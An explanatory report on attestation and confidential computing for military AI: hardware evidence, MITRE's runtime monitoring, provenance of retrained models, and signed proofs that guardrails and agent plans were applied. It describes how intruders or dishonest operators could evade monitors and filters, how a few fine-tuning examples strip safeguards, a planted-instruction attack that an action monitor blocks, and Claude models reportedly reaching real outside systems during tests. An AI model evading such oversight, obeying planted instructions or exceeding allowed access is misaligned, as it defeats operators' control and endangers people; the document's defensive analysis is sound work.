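NVIDIA usually checks a GPU's evidence for the customer through an online service, which collects the customer's IP address and the GPU's unique identity. A classified site would probably not want to disclose either, even if it had an internet connection. NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* describes a method in which the customer's own computer compares the measurements with reference values, but the computer still fetches those values and the certificate status from NVIDIA's cloud. A fully isolated site needs Trust Outpost, a product described in NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed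 Attestation* that stores both on the premises. Customers can get it only by agreement with NVIDIA.

For the example server, the verifier's information would come from several places:

| What the verifier needs | Who supplies it | How it reaches the isolated network |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates for the main processors | Intel | By hand at registration, and again after some security fixes or a processor swap |
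| Secure firmware versions and revoked certificates | Intel | By hand, at least every 30 days |
| GPU reference values and certificate status | NVIDIA | Through Trust Outpost, by agreement |
| Reference values for the virtual machine's software | The vendor that built it, after the force's review | With each approved release |
| Hash of the accepted weights | The office that tested the model | Recorded on site |

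Spina and colleagues want every piece of evidence to be labelled with whom the user has to trust besides the chipmaker. A user may be able to check an Intel processor's quote directly against Intel's certificates but depend on an online service run by NVIDIA to check the GPU's evidence. Another user may depend on a cloud provider's checking service. Verifying everything on the premises avoids depending on these services, which suits a force that does not want its cloud contractor vouching for the contractor's own machines.

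A force that runs its own verifier must still trust the chip makers. It can calculate the correct hash of its own software image, but it relies on NVIDIA for the expected measurements of approved GPU firmware. NVIDIA signs these reference values and keeps the originals outside its customers' networks, where an intruder in a customer's network cannot change them. An intruder cannot alter a local copy without invalidating the signature, but could still block an update, and the verifier would then keep accepting firmware that NVIDIA had withdrawn.

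### What a start-up check leaves out

NVIDIA says attestation typically happens once, at start-up, so it does not detect what administrators do afterwards. Many data centres manage their servers with Kubernetes, a program for deploying software. Schambach and colleagues point out that a Kubernetes administrator can use an ordinary command to open a session inside a running confidential virtual machine and act there with full privileges, without changing the start-up measurements. Their system therefore measures the AI application separately and gives the keys to that application rather than to the whole virtual machine. It also disables the functions that would let an administrator copy the application's memory. The extra check took about 15 milliseconds.

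Attestation also leaves a gap around network settings. NVIDIA's architecture puts network connections between applications outside the trust boundary. The hashes describe the software on a server, so they stay the same if someone plugs a cable into the wrong switch. Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, after a misconfiguration left their supposedly simulated environment connected to the internet. An armed force that relies on an air gap has to inspect the cables, switches and firewalls as well as the server's evidence.

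Approved software can also do something its users would object to. NVIDIA's examples include an application that records the prompts it receives.

### MITRE's continuous checks

Spina and colleagues propose repeating the checks for as long as the model runs. They divide the evidence into three layers. Platform evidence covers the chips, firmware and start-up chain already described. Image evidence covers the software the operator chose to load, including programs, libraries and model files. Runtime evidence covers what the software does after it starts.

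The image layer helps defend against insiders because the platform supplier sets the reference values for the operating system and monitoring tools, and the customer's administrators cannot override them. An administrator with valid credentials could still deploy a new application, but could not approve a modified operating system to hide it. For a classified deployment, the force would have to decide who counts as the platform supplier, since the unit running the server could not override that party's approvals.

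At runtime, monitoring software checks whether anyone has changed important structures in the operating system's kernel, such as the table that directs programs' requests to the right functions. It also records which programs start and which outside addresses they contact, and compares both with approved lists. Checking connections this way would catch some network errors that the start-up measurements miss. For example, if a model on an isolated server tried to reach a public website, the monitor could block it or raise an alarm.

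Spina and colleagues describe limits to this monitoring. Some methods of redirecting the kernel leave the checked tables unchanged, so monitors need extra tests to find them. An intruder who stays within the approved pattern of behaviour does not trigger an alarm. Data can also leak through a permitted connection, for example inside the website names a server looks up.

#### Where the judgement takes place

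In the MITRE draft, a program called the appraiser does the verifier's comparison. It runs inside the protected boundary or right next to it, and only the signed result leaves. This keeps sensitive details such as memory layouts and lists of running programs private. It also saves bandwidth, because a thorough check of the kernel may involve gigabytes of memory, too much to send every minute.

However, an intruder who takes over the virtual machine might also take over the appraiser and sign false results. AMD's chips offer some protection, because the appraiser can run at a higher privilege level than the operating system it examines. The draft also allows a weaker arrangement in which the appraiser is another container within the same TEE. A military buyer should insist on the higher privilege level where the hardware supports it, and still have an outside verifier check the hardware quote.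 Spina and colleagues recommend measuring the appraiser's rules as well, since a badly configured appraiser could approve anything.

They also propose recording all results in a public log that nobody can edit, which would help catch a component that suppresses bad results. On a classified network, the log could not be public. A force could keep one internally for its own auditors, but the vendor and other outsiders could not consult it.

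#### Intervals and verdicts

The draft recommends collecting runtime evidence every 60 seconds by default. The security office can also demand an immediate check, such as after a warning about a new attack. If a server sends no evidence for twice the normal interval (two minutes by default), the system treats the server as having failed the check. Otherwise an intruder could avoid a failed result by cutting off the reports.

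Each layer gets its own verdict, and fixed rules combine them:

| Verdict | Cause | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| PASS | Every active check matches | The server keeps its keys and network access |
| ALERT | The monitor sees unusual behaviour but is still learning what is normal, or policy calls only for a warning | The server keeps its access, and the security office receives an alert |
| FAIL | Wrong firmware, unapproved software, a changed kernel, forbidden behaviour, or a failure on any one GPU | The server loses trust immediately, and the key service revokes its keys |

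The platform layer has no ALERT result, so firmware either passes or fails. After a FAIL, Spina and colleagues recommend replacing the whole software installation instead of repairing it. The replacement has to pass every check before it gets any keys.

The draft describes a workload without its keys as effectively inert, which may be too optimistic for a language model. By the time a check fails, the weights are already decrypted in the GPUs' memory, and the key service cannot take back a key it has delivered. The model could keep answering until something blocked its network traffic or shut down the virtual machine. The draft lists blocking traffic as a possible response, and a military system would need it.

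An automatic shutdown could take a model away from a unit relying on it because of a fault in one GPU or a two-minute break in the network, which an enemy might cause deliberately. The D.C. Circuit feared that a vendor's restrictions might stop a model mid-operation, and a force's own attestation rules could do the same. Commanders can reduce the risk by keeping a second attested server ready and by configuring the less certain behavioural checks to raise an ALERT. The draft's rules do not let them keep a server in service after its platform check has failed.

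### What the MITRE draft adds for AI

Spina and colleagues extend the image and runtime layers to cover things that ordinary programs lack, rather than adding a separate layer for AI.

The draft calls for a hash of the files that contain the system prompt (the standing instructions to the model), filter rules and safety policies. It recommends keeping these files separate from the program's code. If engineers write a filter into the code, only the hash of the whole program covers it, and an auditor who sees that hash change cannot tell whether somebody weakened the filter or fixed an unrelated fault.

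Many systems also let the model look up documents before it answers. The draft requires a signed list of approved sources, and the runtime monitor flags connections to any other source. This works well for a fixed library of manuals, because the list can include a hash of the library. An intelligence database that changes every hour is harder. The list can name the database, and the monitor can confirm that the model consulted it, but neither can verify the records the model found there.

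Much of the software that runs models is written in Python and similar languages, which can load or generate code while running. The standard Linux measurement log captures compiled programs reliably but may miss this code. Spina and colleagues suggest relying on behavioural monitoring to fill the gap. That monitoring covers the main processor, but there is not yet a standard way to collect evidence about what a program does inside a GPU. The MITRE group hopes to develop one with the manufacturers.

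The draft also mentions drift, which the Pentagon raised against Anthropic. An integrity check on the weights would reveal retraining, but it would not reveal hostile instructions in a prompt, which can change a model's answers without changing any hash. The draft allows outside tools to report statistical changes in a model's answers, but leaves the format of their evidence to a later version. According to the draft, attestation largely cannot address prompt attacks or poisoned training data.

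### How many processors can be attested together?

NVIDIA's B200 and B300 systems support confidential computing across up to eight GPUs in one server, with encrypted links between them. Under the MITRE draft, each GPU produces its own report, and if one GPU fails attestation, so does the whole server. Eight GPUs are enough to run some large models, and Asad and Grunseid used eight to run one with 397 billion parameters.

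NVIDIA is extending protection to larger groups of chips. VentureBeat reported that the Vera Rubin NVL72, which NVIDIA announced in January 2026, encrypts the connections among 72 GPUs and 36 main processors. NVIDIA calls the Rubin platform the first to offer a TEE the size of a full rack, and Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reports that it has entered production. The programme of the CC Summit (2026), a conference on confidential computing, listed a June talk on NVIDIA's approach to attesting dozens of GPUs, processors and network switches as one system, which it described as a challenge.

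A data centre with thousands of GPUs can attest its servers or racks one at a time. Combining the results matters most for training, where many machines work on the same model and one compromised machine could corrupt it. Spina and colleagues leave attesting training across several machines to future work. A force that retrains a model on a single eight-GPU server can use existing methods, but there is no settled standard yet for training a frontier model across many machines.

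### How much slower does the model run?

Published measurements range from almost nothing to more than 60 per cent. They differ mainly because the researchers tested different software, models and workloads.

| Who measured | Hardware and task | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid, of Confidential.ai | Four B200s, large model, long answers | About 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, same model and task | About 3% |
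| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, small model, unmodified software | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, training | 10–13% |
| NVIDIA | B300 system, 397-billion-parameter model | 1–7.5% |
| Schambach and colleagues | One H200, small model, short prompts and answers | 35–63% |

NVIDIA, which sells the hardware, gives a headline figure of up to 98 per cent of normal performance, but this describes only the better results in its own table. NVIDIA's full range of results still agrees fairly well with Asad and Grunseid's results for well-configured servers. Asad and Grunseid ran each test twice on the same machine, once with confidential computing and once without, and changed nothing else.

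They also found out where the time goes. The main processor sends the GPU a stream of small jobs, and confidential computing adds about 12 microseconds to each. In one test the software sent about 185 jobs for every step in which the model produced its next tokens (the word fragments that make up an answer):

185 jobs × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds

A step normally took 4.5 milliseconds, so the delay made it about 50 per cent longer. The encryption itself used very little processor time. In a simplified test program, packaging all the jobs of a step into one cut the slowdown from 141 per cent to 4 per cent.

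This helps to explain the poor results from Schambach and colleagues. They tested a small model, which finishes each step quickly, so any fixed delay takes up a larger share of the total time. The slowdown they measured shrank as the server handled more requests at once. Asad and Grunseid's worst single-GPU result had a related cause. The standard software made the GPU wait while each new token travelled back to the main processor. With modified software, the loss in a comparable test was usually about 1 per cent or less.

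Encrypting traffic between GPUs slows a model down, most of all while it reads a prompt, and software changes cannot remove this slowdown. On eight GPUs it was about 14 per cent for answers of 256 tokens, but only about 3 per cent for answers of 2,048. Military systems that read long reports and return brief summaries would therefore see the larger slowdowns. In one test with short answers, the slowdown grew from 9 to 14.5 per cent as the prompts lengthened from about 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. The researchers divided another model's work among the GPUs in a way that needed less communication, and that model slowed by only 2 per cent at the longer prompt length.

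None of these benchmarks includes MITRE's minute-by-minute monitoring, which would add some further overhead. On the measured figures alone, a data centre that loses 3 per cent of its output needs about one extra server for every 32 to make up the loss, and one that loses 35 per cent needs more than one for every two.

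## How can a model's origin and later retraining be traced?

A matching hash confirms that nobody has changed a model since an armed force accepted it. But if the force's engineers train the model for another hour on their own documents, the hash changes, and the new hash doesn't show how much the model changed or why. From the hash alone, a verifier cannot tell a model compressed to save memory from one sabotaged by an enemy. In both cases, the approvals and test results for the old weights no longer apply.

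Armed forces have ordinary reasons to change a model. Fine-tuning, a short round of further training, teaches it military vocabulary or a new task. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on smaller hardware. Both change the hash of the weights. Engineers can also leave the original weights alone and attach an adapter, a small set of extra trained weights. The hash of the original weights then still matches even though the model behaves differently, so the verifier has to measure the adapter as well.

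The verifier needs the model's provenance, a record of which approved weights the engineers started from, what data and settings they used, and what model they produced.

### How much can a little retraining change?

Experiments on safeguards suggest that a force should not carry an old approval over to a retrained model, even when the retraining was brief. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites a 2024 study in which Qi and colleagues broke the safety training of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo with as few as ten hostile examples, for less than $0.20. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute found that a few dozen examples could remove a model's safeguards within minutes, and that techniques meant to prevent such tampering were still inadequate.

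Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened safety training, though less than fine-tuning intended to break the safeguards. A military team teaching a model to read maintenance reports could therefore weaken its safeguards unintentionally.

Compression may do less harm to safeguards. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) compared an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a version compressed to four bits per weight. The compressed version scored 51.4 per cent on a general knowledge test, against 58.9 per cent for the original. It gave toxic replies to 12 of 500 test prompts, against 13 for the original. The comparison covered only one small model, and the two set-ups also differed in how much text the model could take in at once.

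Removing a model's safeguards takes little computing power, so the size of a training run is a poor guide to whether the model needs new tests. Gomes criticises European Union guidelines for giving new legal duties only to those who modify a model significantly, because the guidelines judge significance by computing power and removing safeguards uses too little to count. The EU's AI Act does not cover military systems, but a defence ministry that set a similar threshold would leave the same gap.

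### Signatures and bills of materials

A developer can sign a model's weights as it would any other software. A large model comes as many files, so the signing tool hashes each one, lists the hashes in a short file called a manifest, and signs the manifest. A force that holds the developer's public key can then check a new release without obtaining its hash separately.

The signature shows who published the model but not how they made it. It also stops matching once the force retrains the weights. The force can sign the retrained weights with its own key, but that signature doesn't link them to the developer's original weights.

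An AI bill of materials records some of this history in a machine-readable list of what went into a model: the base model, datasets, software libraries and licences, ideally with a version and a hash for each. CycloneDX and SPDX, two formats that companies already used to list the components of ordinary software, now have entries for models and datasets.

Buyers do not always learn which base model a product was built on. Rakuten AI 3.0 was launched in March 2026 as Japan's largest model, with partial funding from the government's AI programme. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that the model's configuration files showed it was built on the Chinese model DeepSeek V3. Another government-funded Japanese model and Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, are built on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba.

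In November 2026 two committees of the US House of Representatives called for a standard that would let buyers identify the model underneath a product, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026). The committees want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and critical infrastructure. Such a standard would naturally take the form of a bill of materials, but its accuracy depends on the seller. A seller hiding a Chinese base model could leave it off the list and edit the configuration file, which is ordinary text. A signature would prove who wrote the list, and could help a buyer hold the seller responsible later, but it would not prove that the list is accurate.

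### Recording each step as it happens

The training system can also write the record itself while the work is going on. *Atlas* (2025) sets out a design in which a program called an attestation client runs alongside each stage of a model's production. After each stage the client signs a record of what went in and what came out. It includes the hash of the record for each input, so the records form a chain:

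record 2 = Sign(hash of output ‖ description of the step ‖ hash of record 1)

If someone rewrites record 1, its hash no longer matches the one stored in record 2. The clients also send every record to a public log like the one in the MITRE draft, which makes it hard for an operator to delete the record of a step afterwards.

A dishonest operator could still run training that doesn't match the record. *Atlas* takes a single hash of a whole data file, but training programs usually read the file repeatedly, so the operator could replace some of the data after the client has hashed it. The design also does not protect the GPU, where most training takes place.

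### Training inside a TEE

To close these gaps, engineers can run the training inside a trusted execution environment. The chip then signs evidence that a particular operation produced a specific output from specific inputs. Researchers call this property attestation.

*Laminator* (2024) was the first software framework to trace a machine-learning model's origin with hardware support. It used SGX, an older Intel technology that protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. A script inside the protected area hashed the training data, the settings, the model's architecture and the finished model, and the processor signed the hashes together. Other scripts attested to a model's accuracy on a test set, or to the fact that a given answer came from a given model. By matching the hashes, a verifier could combine these attestations to show, for example, that an answer came from a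 model that was trained on a certain dataset and had reached a certain accuracy.

The extra work added at most 0.32 per cent to training time, according to *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations*, a talk by Asokan, one of Laminator's designers. But Laminator ran only on the main processor, and it was tested on small classifiers for census records, photographs of faces and film reviews. The largest had under 15 million parameters (weights), while a small language model today has several billion.

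Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, extended the method to language models. Their system runs in an Intel confidential virtual machine with an NVIDIA H100 GPU. For fine-tuning, the signed record contains hashes of:

- the starting model and its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens
- the training settings and the type of operation
- the training data and any adapter
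- the finished model

The record also includes the GPU's attestation evidence. No outside party has to take part during training, so the operator can keep the record and show it to a verifier months later. For example, a force could train a model now and let an ally check it before a joint exercise.

#### Hashing data that does not fit in memory

Training datasets are often too large for the protected memory, so they stay on a disk that the host controls. Chantasantitam and colleagues stop the host from swapping the data by hashing each record at the moment the training program reads it. But training programs read records in random order, so an ordinary running hash would give a different result each time, even for the same data.

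The researchers use a multiset hash instead. The system hashes each record *d* together with its position in the dataset, and multiplies the results:

MSH = h(d₁ ‖ 1) × h(d₂ ‖ 2) × … × h(dₙ ‖ n), modulo a large prime

Multiplication gives the same answer in any order, so the final value identifies the dataset however the program shuffles it. Including each record's position prevents the host from secretly supplying record 7 when the program asks for record 3. If the program reads a record twice, that record counts twice.

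The table gives the extra time for this as a share of the total running time.

| Operation | Data held in protected memory | Data read from disk |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning three models of about 4 to 8 billion parameters | 0.1–0.2% | 1.4–2.3% |
| Training GPT-2, a small older model, from scratch | 0.01% | 5.6% |
| Testing three models on general knowledge | 0.9–2.5% | 7.7–11.2% |
| Preparing a dataset for training | 0.4% | 38% |

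Quantization, which needed no dataset in this test, added an overhead of 4.8 per cent. Preparing data has a high overhead because the computer does little with each record apart from hashing it, but engineers need to prepare each dataset only once. These figures exclude the overhead of confidential computing itself.

The researchers also checked their protocol with a program that searches for logical flaws in security designs, and found that an attacker who controls the host could not forge a record. Their analysis assumes that the chips work as advertised and that the model fits on one GPU, and it excludes physical attacks. Developers could in principle split the training data among several machines, because each can calculate its own share of the multiset hash, but the researchers leave open how to detect a machine that cheats.

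### Attaching test results to the new weights

A record of descent proves where a retrained model came from, but someone still has to test how the model behaves. Schnabl and colleagues designed a way to tie test results to the exact weights tested when the model's owner and the tester distrust each other.

The owner can first compress the model inside a TEE, which signs the hashes of the original and compressed versions. For the test, the owner loads the encrypted weights into a fresh TEE, and the tester loads encrypted questions and test code. Neither can read the other's material. The TEE runs the test, releases one overall score, and signs it together with the hashes of the model, the questions and the code. Before the model is later loaded for use, another TEE compares the model's hash with the published record and stops if they differ.

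This would suit a defence ministry with classified test questions and a vendor with secret weights. The ministry could test the model while keeping the scenarios that worry it hidden from the vendor, and the vendor could not train the model to pass the test questions.

The prototype produced only 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the full-precision model on a GPU without protection. It ran on ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud because the researchers' chosen type of TEE could not use a GPU. Using ordinary processors made each token 21.7 times as expensive, and the TEE roughly doubled that price. Schnabl and colleagues expected that suitable GPUs could reduce the overhead to about five times. The later tests by Chantasantitam and colleagues indicate that it can fall much further, since attesting a general knowledge test on an H100 added at most about 11 per cent.

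Schnabl and colleagues also let an owner test the compressed model and deploy the full one, treating the score as an approximation of the full model's. A military buyer should avoid this where it can, because the two versions scored more than seven percentage points apart on general knowledge. A buyer with suitable GPUs can test the version it will deploy.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can replace the trusted chip. The computer produces evidence that it carried out a calculation correctly, and anyone can check that evidence without seeing the secret inputs or having to trust Intel, NVIDIA or the machine's owner.

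Generating proofs is still far too slow for this purpose. Asokan gives a figure of about 13 minutes for proving one answer from a language model. Attesting one answer with the H100 system added only 17 to 29 seconds, mostly to hash the model, and a conversation of 50 prompts took hardly any longer because the system hashed the model only once. For training, Asokan gives about 15 minutes per step, based on a small image classifier. At that rate, a run of 1,000 steps would take more than ten days to prove, and a large language model would take far longer per step.

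### A model trained on classified data, step by step

Suppose a vendor supplies weights A. A defence ministry fine-tunes them on classified reports to produce weights B, compresses B to produce weights C, and installs C on a server. If every machine involved supports attestation, the ministry could build up this record:

| Step | What the signed record contains | What an ally could see | What stays unproven |
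|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor releases A | Hash of A | The hash and the vendor's signature | How the vendor trained A |
| Staff prepare the reports for training | Hashes of the data before and after | The two hashes | Whether the reports are accurate and free of planted text |
| Fine-tuning turns A into B | Hashes of A, the data, the settings and B, plus GPU evidence | That B came from A | How B behaves |
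| Compression turns B into C | Hashes of B, the settings and C, plus GPU evidence | That C came from B | How far C behaves like B |
| Testers examine C | Hashes of C and the questions, plus the score | The score, if the ministry shares it | How C behaves in situations that the testers left out |
| The server loads C | Start-up evidence that includes the hash of C | That C is running, if the ministry shares the evidence | What officers do with the answers |

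The ally can follow the hashes from C back to A without reading any reports. The vendor could use the same records to confirm that the ministry ran an agreed safety test after retraining.

Engineers must make sure that the hashes in successive records can be linked. The ministry's archive probably identifies the prepared reports by an ordinary hash, while the training record contains a multiset hash of the same data. Chantasantitam and colleagues provide for a separate signed statement that both hashes came from one dataset. If the ministry leaves it out, the chain has a gap between the archive and the training record, even though both records are genuine.

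A hash of secret data can also leak information. A spy with a stolen copy of the reports could hash them and confirm that the ministry had trained its model on exactly those documents. The ministry could prevent this by having the TEE mix a secret random number into the hash before signing it. The ally could then no longer recognise a dataset that both countries hold, unless the ministry told it the number.

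#### Where the chain breaks

If an engineer adjusts B on an ordinary workstation, the altered weights have a hash that matches no record, and the server can refuse to load them. The ministry loses some time but finds out about the change.

An insider could do more damage by tampering with the original model file before the first attested step, because every later record would be genuine and the chain would lead back to the altered file. The verifier must therefore check that the first hash in the chain is the one the vendor signed. It also needs a list of withdrawn versions, because an old model's records remain valid even after a flaw is discovered.

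The vendor's own training is the hardest part to attest because there is no standard for attesting training runs across many machines. For the base model, the ministry has the vendor's signature and description, along with its own test results.

Even a complete record would only partly address the Pentagon's fear that Anthropic might deliver a poisoned update. It could show that the new version of Claude was made by training the old one on a particular dataset. Anthropic would then have to let government reviewers read the data, and they would have to recognise the harmful examples in it. Chantasantitam and colleagues used a modest fine-tuning dataset, which has more than 52,000 entries. Qi and colleagues broke a model's safety training with ten hostile examples when they used no other data, so reviewers might have to find very few harmful entries.

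### Armed forces that download a model

A force that wants to avoid all of this can take an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, and retrain it alone. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had built a military question-answering tool called ChatBIT on an early version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model. Some of them worked at the Academy of Military Science, the main research institute of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Meta's licence banned military use, but the company had no technical means of enforcing the ban once the researchers had the weights. Outsiders learned which model ChatBIT was built on because the researchers had named it in a published paper.

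The PLA can now use capable Chinese models instead. According to ChinaTechNews.com, the House committees found procurement records in which the PLA sought servers to run DeepSeek and Qwen for a command system. The PLA has also explored running these and other Chinese models on isolated internal networks to write software and operate AI agents.

A hash cannot show that a model was trained to imitate another model's outputs, a technique called distillation. Baptista (2026), in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, reports that researchers linked to the PLA have trained Chinese models on the outputs of OpenAI and Anthropic models, in one case for a system meant to run entirely inside military networks. The new model need not contain any of the original's weights, so its files may carry no trace of the original.

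Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accuses Alibaba of distilling Claude to help train three generations of Qwen. At its peak, Anthropic says, the operation drew nearly 3 million exchanges a day from Claude through more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic competes with Alibaba and is describing its own investigation. If its account is right, some of Claude's abilities may have reached the PLA through Qwen without Claude's safeguards, which distillation does not carry over.

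Russian developers have also used American AI. Tucker (2026), in *Russia is weaponizing US-built AI to make killer drones, cyberattack bots*, also reports its use for fake news and criticises the Trump administration for not acting on AI companies' warnings. Anthropic's report, published the day before, describes a small freelance team in Russia that used Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones. The team reached Claude over the internet through rented servers that hid its location. Anthropic judged that the team was not a state body and could not verify the team's claims of government funding.

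Each drone was to carry its own small language model, which would decide whether to attack, observe or return. The team designed the system to choose targets, including people, and order a detonation without human approval. The team tested the swarm in simulation and loaded code onto real circuit boards. Anthropic does not name the model on which the onboard model was based.

Anthropic could ban this team because Claude runs on servers that Anthropic can monitor. A ban has no effect on a model that already runs on the user's own machines. In Mali, a developer used Claude to help build a surveillance platform covering all three national mobile networks for a state intelligence service. The finished platform used local models, and Anthropic acknowledges that closing the developer's account did not stop it.

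### Users who do not want to prove anything

Every method of attested training relies on whoever trains the model to run it and hand over the records. A PLA unit that retrains Qwen on an isolated network has no reason to do either, and can train on chips without attestation functions.

Investigators can sometimes work out a model's origin without help. If soldiers recover a drone with its memory intact, analysts can compare the model's hash with those of published models, which works if nobody has retrained it. Light fine-tuning usually leaves most weights close to their original values, so an analyst with both files may still recognise the parent. Heavy retraining makes this harder, and a model distilled from a closed one may share no weights with it. So far, much of the public evidence has come from the developers' own papers, procurement notices and configuration files, all of which a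 careful military could withhold.

A checker can more easily insist on provenance records when the user wants something from it. A US agency can refuse to buy a product whose seller will not identify the base model. An ally can keep an undocumented model off a shared network. A vendor can withhold the decryption key for its weights from any machine that fails attestation, but a developer that has published its weights no longer has this option.

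Gomes argues for building controls into chips, which would log training runs and limit the computing power available to users who refuse attestation. The transition would be difficult, Gomes says, partly because existing chips would remain in use for years. Setting the limit would also be difficult, because retraining needs so little computing power. Chantasantitam and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model in about four and a half hours on one GPU, so a limit low enough to prevent that would also stop a university student from using a single chip for an afternoon.

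## How can anyone prove that the safeguards and usage rules were applied?

Provenance records track a model's weights, but many of a military system's restrictions are in the software around the weights. An administrator can loosen a filter or add a tool in seconds without changing the model's hash.

Suppose an analyst asks an AI agent on a classified server to summarise reports about a bridge and send the summary to a liaison officer in an allied army. The policy layer might check that the analyst may read those reports, screen the summary for informants' names, and hold the message until a supervisor approves it. A start-up measurement can show that the server's software was set up to do all this, but not that it did so for this message.

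### The parts of the policy layer

| Part | What a start-up measurement can prove | What needs evidence for each request | What stays outside the computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| System instructions | The approved text is on the server | The model received that text with this request | Whether the text expresses what commanders intended |
| Input and output filters | The filter's code, weights and blocking threshold | The filter screened this request and this answer | Whether an answer it passed was really harmless |
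| Tool permissions | The list of permitted tools and the program that enforces it | Which tool the agent used, and with what details | What happened in the world as a result |
| User roles | The rules for each role | Which account made the request | Who was at the keyboard, and with what legal authority |
| Human approval | The software waits for an approval | Someone approved this exact action | Whether that person understood it |
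| Logs | The logging program and its signing key | The program recorded this event | Events that never passed through the program |

Proving that the system instructions were applied requires evidence for each request, because the serving software builds a new prompt every time from the instructions, the user's question and any retrieved documents. A fault or a dishonest operator could leave the instructions out even if the approved file on the disk is unchanged.

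A model's answers also depend on its sampling rules. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and separate software uses these rules to pick one. Someone who changed the rules could steer the answers without touching the prompt or the filters. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) therefore includes the sampling rules among the settings whose hashes a server should attest.

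### Proof that a filter screened one reply

The Proof-of-Guardrail system, which Jin and colleagues published in March 2026, produces evidence for individual replies. It works in five steps:

1. The developer places an open-source guardrail inside a wrapper program. The TEE measures the wrapper, including the guardrail, as it loads.
2. The wrapper loads the developer's private agent. The TEE does not measure the agent, so its prompts stay secret.
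3. The wrapper gives the agent only one route to a language model, through a small server inside the TEE. All inputs, tool calls and answers pass through this server, which applies the guardrail to them.
4. When a reply is ready, the wrapper hashes the user's input together with the response. The TEE signs this hash along with the measurement of the wrapper.
5. The user recalculates both hashes and checks the signature against the certificates of the TEE's provider.

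The signed document can be written as

Sign(measurement of wrapper ‖ hash(input, response))

The measurement identifies the guardrail, and the hash links it to one exchange. Because the wrapper's code is public, users can calculate the correct measurement without asking the developer.

Jin and colleagues simulated three kinds of tampering. They changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a byte of the signed document in 100, and the response in another 100. The verification step detected every change.

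Running in the TEE made the guardrails and the agent 25 to 38 per cent slower. On one set of questions, the average time to generate a response rose from about 2.1 seconds to 2.8. Each attestation took about 100 milliseconds to produce and 5 to check. The server cost less than $5 a day ($0.192 an hour), but that was about 18 times as much as the small server that would have been enough without the TEE, mainly because the TEE has to hold a complete small operating system in memory.

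The researchers tested the system on commercial chatbots, not military systems. They used OpenClaw, an open-source agent, with questions from public datasets, and demonstrated it as a bot on the messaging service Telegram. That version left the user's input out of the signed hash, so a proof attached to the reply "No" would be valid for any question. A military version should always sign the question and the answer together.

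Few customers can get evidence of this kind from a large AI provider today. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of ways to govern AI models in use, finds that Google's and Amazon's main AI services do not offer attested answers, although both companies sell the underlying TEEs. It rates the technique as "near-term" and estimates that providers could comply within two to three years if a regulator required it. Microsoft already offers a confidential AI service on its Azure cloud.

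### A valid proof from a filter that missed

One of the guardrails in the trial was Llama Guard 3, a small model that labels messages as safe or unsafe. Its recall on unsafe content was 0.54, which means that it caught 54 per cent of the unsafe messages. Its precision was 0.59, so 41 per cent of the messages it flagged were harmless. At those rates, a batch with 50 unsafe requests would come out roughly like this:

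| | Filter flags it | Filter passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests | 27 | 23 | 50 |
| Safe requests | 19 | 151 | 170 |

About 23 unsafe requests would pass, each with a valid proof, because the proof confirms only that the filter ran. Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise their system as proof of safety.

These figures describe one small filter on everyday chat messages. A military filter would look for other things, such as attempts to track a country's own citizens, and could perform better or worse. The verifier needs the filter's error rates as well as its hash. Testers could connect the error rates to the hash with the kind of attested audit that already links test scores to a model's weights.

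Because the guardrail is public, a dishonest developer can practise against it in private until the agent's harmful answers get through, rather than rely on chance. A secret filter would make this harder, but users could no longer calculate its hash. For a classified system, reviewers from the armed force and the vendor could inspect the filter together and give other users only the hash.

The unmeasured agent is another weak point. If it can run commands inside the TEE, it may be able to bypass the guardrail, so Jin and colleagues suggest restricting it to text prompts. In the trial, the Llama Guard filter also ran on an outside company's computers. The measurement covered the code that called the filter and acted on its output, but not the filter's weights. On an isolated network, the filter would have to run locally, and engineers could then measure its weights too.

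### Checking what an agent does

An agent that can send messages or change files needs more than a text filter. In *KNOX*, Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026) describe a system that checks each action against a plan. They built it for regulators who want to observe AI models before release, and ran it on an Intel processor with an NVIDIA H100 GPU.

In the bridge example, a planning model would read the analyst's request before the agent opened any reports. It would write a policy manifest listing the expected tool calls in order, the laws that apply, the operating-system functions that the tools may use, and the conditions for stopping. The TEE signs the manifest. A different model then does the work, and a monitor compares each action it proposes with the next one in the plan:

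hash(proposed action) = hash(expected action)

If an enemy had planted a sentence in one of the reports telling the agent to send the summary to another address, the hash of that action would not match, and the monitor would block it. The monitor records every action and verdict in a hash chain, and one hardware signature covers the whole chain. This added less than 1 per cent to the running time, not counting the overhead of the TEE.

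In tests with simulated tools, the checks against exact rules made no mistakes. Duddu and colleagues used another AI model as a judge of whether each disclosure of personal data complied with European or American privacy law, and its results varied with the model doing the work:

| Model doing the work | Unlawful disclosures blocked | Lawful disclosures allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 100% | 96% |
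| Ministral 3 | 100% | 90% |
| Gemma 3 | 81.8% | 92.5% |

With Gemma, about 9 of every 50 unlawful disclosures would get through, and the signed record would list each of them as compliant.

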